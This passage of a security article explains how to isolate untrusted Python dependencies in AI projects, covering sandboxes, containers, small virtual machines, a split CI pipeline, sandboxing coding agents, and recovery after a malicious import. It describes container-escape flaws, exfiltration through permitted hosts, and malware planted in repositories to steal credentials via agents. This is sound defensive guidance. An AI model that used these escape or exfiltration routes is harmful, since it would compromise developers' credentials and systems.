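json.dumps = announced

# main.py
import helper
import json

print(json.dumps({"customer": "Ana"}))
```

Running `main.py` prints:

```
helper saw: {'customer': 'Ana'}
{"customer": "Ana"}
```

The main program never calls anything in `helper`, but `helper` still reads the customer's name. A malicious module could use the same access to change a function meant to restrict it.

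Hiding dangerous functions from imported code doesn't work well, because Python lets code inspect objects and follow their connections to classes, modules and other functions. A sandbox has to block every path to a dangerous function. Python's developers disabled its restricted mode, `rexec`, in version 2.3 because they couldn't easily fix its security holes. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, spent three years on another sandbox, pysandbox, and gave up in 2013 after concluding that the design couldn't work.

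Even a perfect sandbox for Python code wouldn't confine the machine code in extension modules. An AI program can't simply exclude these modules, because PyTorch and NumPy depend on them, so the isolation boundary has to be outside the process.

### Stronger boundaries

The simplest boundary is a separate process under a different user account. The email program could send each message to a worker process that imports transformers and returns a topic. The operating system would stop the worker from reading the developer's files, provided the file permissions deny its account access. A separate process under the same account would help much less, since the malware in agent-framework read other processes' environment variables.

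The main program and the worker have to exchange data in a format that can't carry code, such as JSON. Python's standard `multiprocessing` module uses pickle, so a malicious worker could send back a result that runs code in the main program. Passing data between processes takes some time, and someone has to manage the extra account. A worker that uses a graphics processor (GPU) also needs access to the GPU's driver, and if several workers use the same model, each normally loads its own copy into the GPU's limited memory.

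A container goes further by giving a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Malware inside can't read the developer's home directory unless someone has shared it with the container, but people often share the whole directory or pass in all their environment variables for convenience. A container on a cloud machine may also be able to reach the address that issues identity tokens, so the team has to block that address separately. Containers start quickly, but their images need regular updates.

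All containers on a machine share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let malware escape its container. If the container has GPU access, malware may also be able to exploit flaws in Nvidia's driver and the software that connects it to the container. The security company Wiz reported flaws in that connecting software in 2024 and 2025 (CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266) that could let a malicious container take over the host. A team that runs untrusted code in GPU containers has to update this software as promptly as the kernel.

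A small virtual machine has its own kernel, so malware needs a flaw in the virtualisation software to escape. That software exposes far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does. Amazon's Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in about an eighth of a second, but each machine needs its own memory, and someone has to maintain its kernel and disk image. Small virtual machines are less practical for jobs that need a GPU. The simplest arrangement gives each virtual machine a whole GPU, which is expensive if the job uses only a fraction of it. Some small virtualisation programs leave out GPU support to keep the software simple.

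A disposable build runner is a fresh machine, usually virtual, that is deleted after one job, so malware can't remain on its disk for the next one. Malware can still steal anything available during the job or pass altered files on through a shared cache. The runner also has to download its dependencies every time, so it needs a lock file. Teams often keep GPU machines running because they are costly and slow to start. These machines may keep malicious packages in local caches, a risk Microsoft warns about for build machines that customers manage themselves. Most tests can run without a GPU, so a team can keep a few GPU machines for the tests that need them and wipe their disks between jobs.

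What is inside an isolation boundary often matters more than the type of boundary. The malware scanner that installed mlflow-ui in July was meant to run unknown packages, but it held real credentials. According to *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026), StepSecurity avoids this in its own scanner by running each package in a new sandbox with no useful credentials. A monitor records every process and network connection, and the sandbox is destroyed afterwards.

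### Redesigning a build pipeline

Suppose the developer turns the email classifier into a PyPI package. At first, one job on GitHub installs the newest dependencies, runs the tests with a model provider's key, builds a wheel and publishes it. Any dependency could steal the key, publish its own version of the package or change the wheel. Splitting the job into three removes most of these opportunities:

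```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  build:
    permissions: { contents: read }
    # install locked build tools, build the wheel, record its hash

  test:
    needs: build
    permissions: { contents: read }
    # import third-party code, with no secrets and no network

  publish:
    needs: [build, test]
    environment: pypi
    permissions: { id-token: write }
    # check the hash and upload the wheel
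```

This is an outline, so it leaves out the commands. The team can make the change in six steps:

1. **Remove all permissions by default.** The first line does this, and each job then gets only what it needs. GitHub's standard checkout step can leave the job's access token on disk, so the team sets `persist-credentials: false`.
2. **Build with few packages.** The build job installs only the build tools, from a lock file with hashes, and restores no cache. It records the wheel's hash as an output of the job.
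3. **Test without secrets or a network.** The test job first downloads the dependencies as wheels, which doesn't run their code. It then installs and imports them in a container with no network.
4. **Move tests that need a model provider.** A separate job runs these with a key that has a low spending limit. It can connect only to the provider's address.
5. **Publish from a job that imports nothing from the project.** The job downloads the finished wheel, compares its hash with the one from the build job and uploads it. The hash check matters because malicious code in the test job might replace the stored wheel. The `pypi` environment makes a person approve the upload.
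6. **Use credentials that expire quickly.** Trusted publishing already does this for the upload to PyPI. Cloud access should work the same way and cover only the resources that the job uses.

The main commands for step 3 could look like this, where `run-tests.sh` installs the packages from the `wheels` directory and starts pytest:

```sh
python -m pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
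    --dest wheels -r requirements.txt

docker run --rm --network none \
    --mount type=bind,src="$PWD",dst=/work,readonly \
    <test image> sh /work/run-tests.sh
```

With this arrangement, the agent-framework malware would have run in the container but found no useful keys. It couldn't have requested a token or sent anything to webhook.site. AI in Testing Daily likewise recommends removing `id-token: write` from jobs that install or test packages. It also suggests blocking webhook.site, but an attacker can easily switch to another service. A list of permitted hosts is stronger because it blocks every address not on it.

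The downloading steps still need PyPI, GitHub and the registry that holds the test image. A team may not know what else its builds contact. Sharma recommends using a monitor that StepSecurity sells to record the connections over several runs before blocking any. The recording should start from a build with locked, checked dependencies, or the list of allowed connections could include an attacker's server.

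The new pipeline takes longer to run and needs more upkeep. The team has to download any model files in advance and update the list of hosts when a service moves. For a package that other people install, the extra time and work are reasonable because they keep its dependencies away from the publishing credential.

### What a malicious import can still do

A malicious dependency runs in the same process as pytest and could make a failing test appear to pass, so the team can't rely on the test job's results. It could also do nothing harmful when it detects a build runner and activate only on users' machines. If the classifier lists that dependency, its users will install the malware directly from PyPI, however carefully the team has separated its jobs.

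Build tools have to write the wheel, so a malicious tool can add code to it. The hash check in the publishing job would still pass, because the build job recorded the hash after the change. The release would also get a valid attestation. Comparing the wheel with the source code or with an independent rebuild could expose the change, unless the rebuild used the same malicious tool.

A training job has to read the data and write the weights, so isolation can't block malicious changes to the weights without also blocking legitimate ones. The team can make the data read-only, save the new weights in a separate place and evaluate them in another job. Separate storage protects earlier models, and the evaluation may reveal crude damage, but it could miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

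Malware can also send stolen data to permitted hosts. Many customers share a cloud storage service or code-hosting site, so permission to contact it may let malware upload files to the attacker's account there. The fake Aliyun packages, for example, sent their data to Alibaba's own cloud. A proxy that allows only particular accounts or paths on a host blocks more of these uploads than a list of permitted host names does.

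Short-lived credentials, such as PyPI's, which expire after 15 minutes, help if someone has to examine the stolen data before using it. They do little against malware like that in durabletask, which acts within seconds, so each credential's permissions still need to be narrow.

### Coding agents

A coding agent usually runs commands under the developer's account. If it installs a package and runs the tests, the package's code gets all the developer's permissions, including access to files unrelated to the project. Many agents ask before they run a command, but a developer who approves `pytest` is also approving all the code that the tests import, which is too much to review in a prompt.

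Okta, an identity-management vendor, points out that developers often connect experimental agents to real company systems using tokens stored in configuration files. Anyone who copies such a token can use it from another machine, often for a long time. Okta recommends short-lived tokens tied to a private key on the developer's machine, so a stolen token won't work elsewhere. Malware could still use the token on the developer's machine, and if it can also copy the private key, it could use the token from another machine.

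Malware can sometimes run without the agent installing anything. Researchers told 404 Media (*Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*) that in June 2026 attackers added malware to Microsoft repositories to steal credentials when developers opened them in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Microsoft took more than 70 repositories offline. StepSecurity found that one planted file ran the malware when a developer opened the folder in the editor VS Code, with no agent involved. Developers and agents should therefore open unfamiliar repositories only in a sandbox.

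A container or virtual machine for an agent should hold a copy of the project, but not the developer's home directory or cloud logins. The agent can have a GitHub token that lets it propose but not approve changes to one repository, unlike the owner's token that LiteLLM had given its agents. The agent also needs access to its model, which a proxy outside the sandbox can provide by adding the provider's key to each request. Malicious code can then use the model, up to a spending limit, but can't take the key.

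Files can carry malware back out of the sandbox. An agent's changes may include a build script, an editor setting or a new dependency that runs when the developer opens or tests the project on the laptop. The developer has to review these changes before doing either, and can leave the testing to the build pipeline.

### Recovering from a malicious import

Uninstalling the package doesn't make stolen keys safe again or stop a process the malware has already started, and `pip uninstall` runs any startup hook again. The next build could also reinstall the package from a cache or mirror.

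The order of the cleanup matters because new credentials on an infected machine can be stolen like the old ones. Taylor lists credential replacement first, followed by rebuilding from a clean image and checking the logs. That gets the urgency right, but "replacing" covers two actions that a team should do at different times. It should cancel the old credentials immediately, from another machine, and put new ones only on clean machines:

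1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network and pause its build jobs. Don't start Python on it, even for `pip show`. An investigator who needs evidence can copy the disk and examine the copy with tools that don't run Python's startup files.
2. **Cancel the exposed credentials from a clean machine.** This covers everything the process could read or request, including cloud identities, publishing tokens and model-provider keys. The team also has to check who may publish its packages, in case the attacker added an account.
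3. **Find the other copies.** Search lock files, build logs, images, mirrors and caches for the malicious versions. For agent-framework, the hooks are called `agent_framework_meta.pth` and `af_runtime_diag.pth`, and a search for only one name would miss the other version.
4. **Rebuild from a clean image.** Taylor advises against installing an older version over the malicious one. For agent-framework, the team should pin the rebuilt environment to 1.26.0.
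5. **Issue new credentials to the rebuilt machines.** The team can use the opportunity to give each one fewer permissions than before.
6. **Check how the old credentials were used.** The cloud and build logs may show unfamiliar logins, new accounts or changes to workflows since the infection. Any of these could give the attacker a way back in.

Cancelling a credential doesn't always end access immediately. According to Cornelißen, stolen Azure tokens can remain valid for up to 24 hours, even after a company removes the trust arrangement that let the workflow get them. The company can also remove the identity's rights to particular resources, which Azure checks separately from the token. It needs to monitor the logs for at least those 24 hours.

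Anything that the infected build runner produced is also suspect. After the axios attack in spring, Microsoft (2026) advised users of its build service to treat container images, deployment files and published packages this way. A team should rebuild them on a clean runner after fixing the dependencies. If it has published an affected package, it also has to withdraw that version and warn the people who installed it, since their machines may need the same cleanup.
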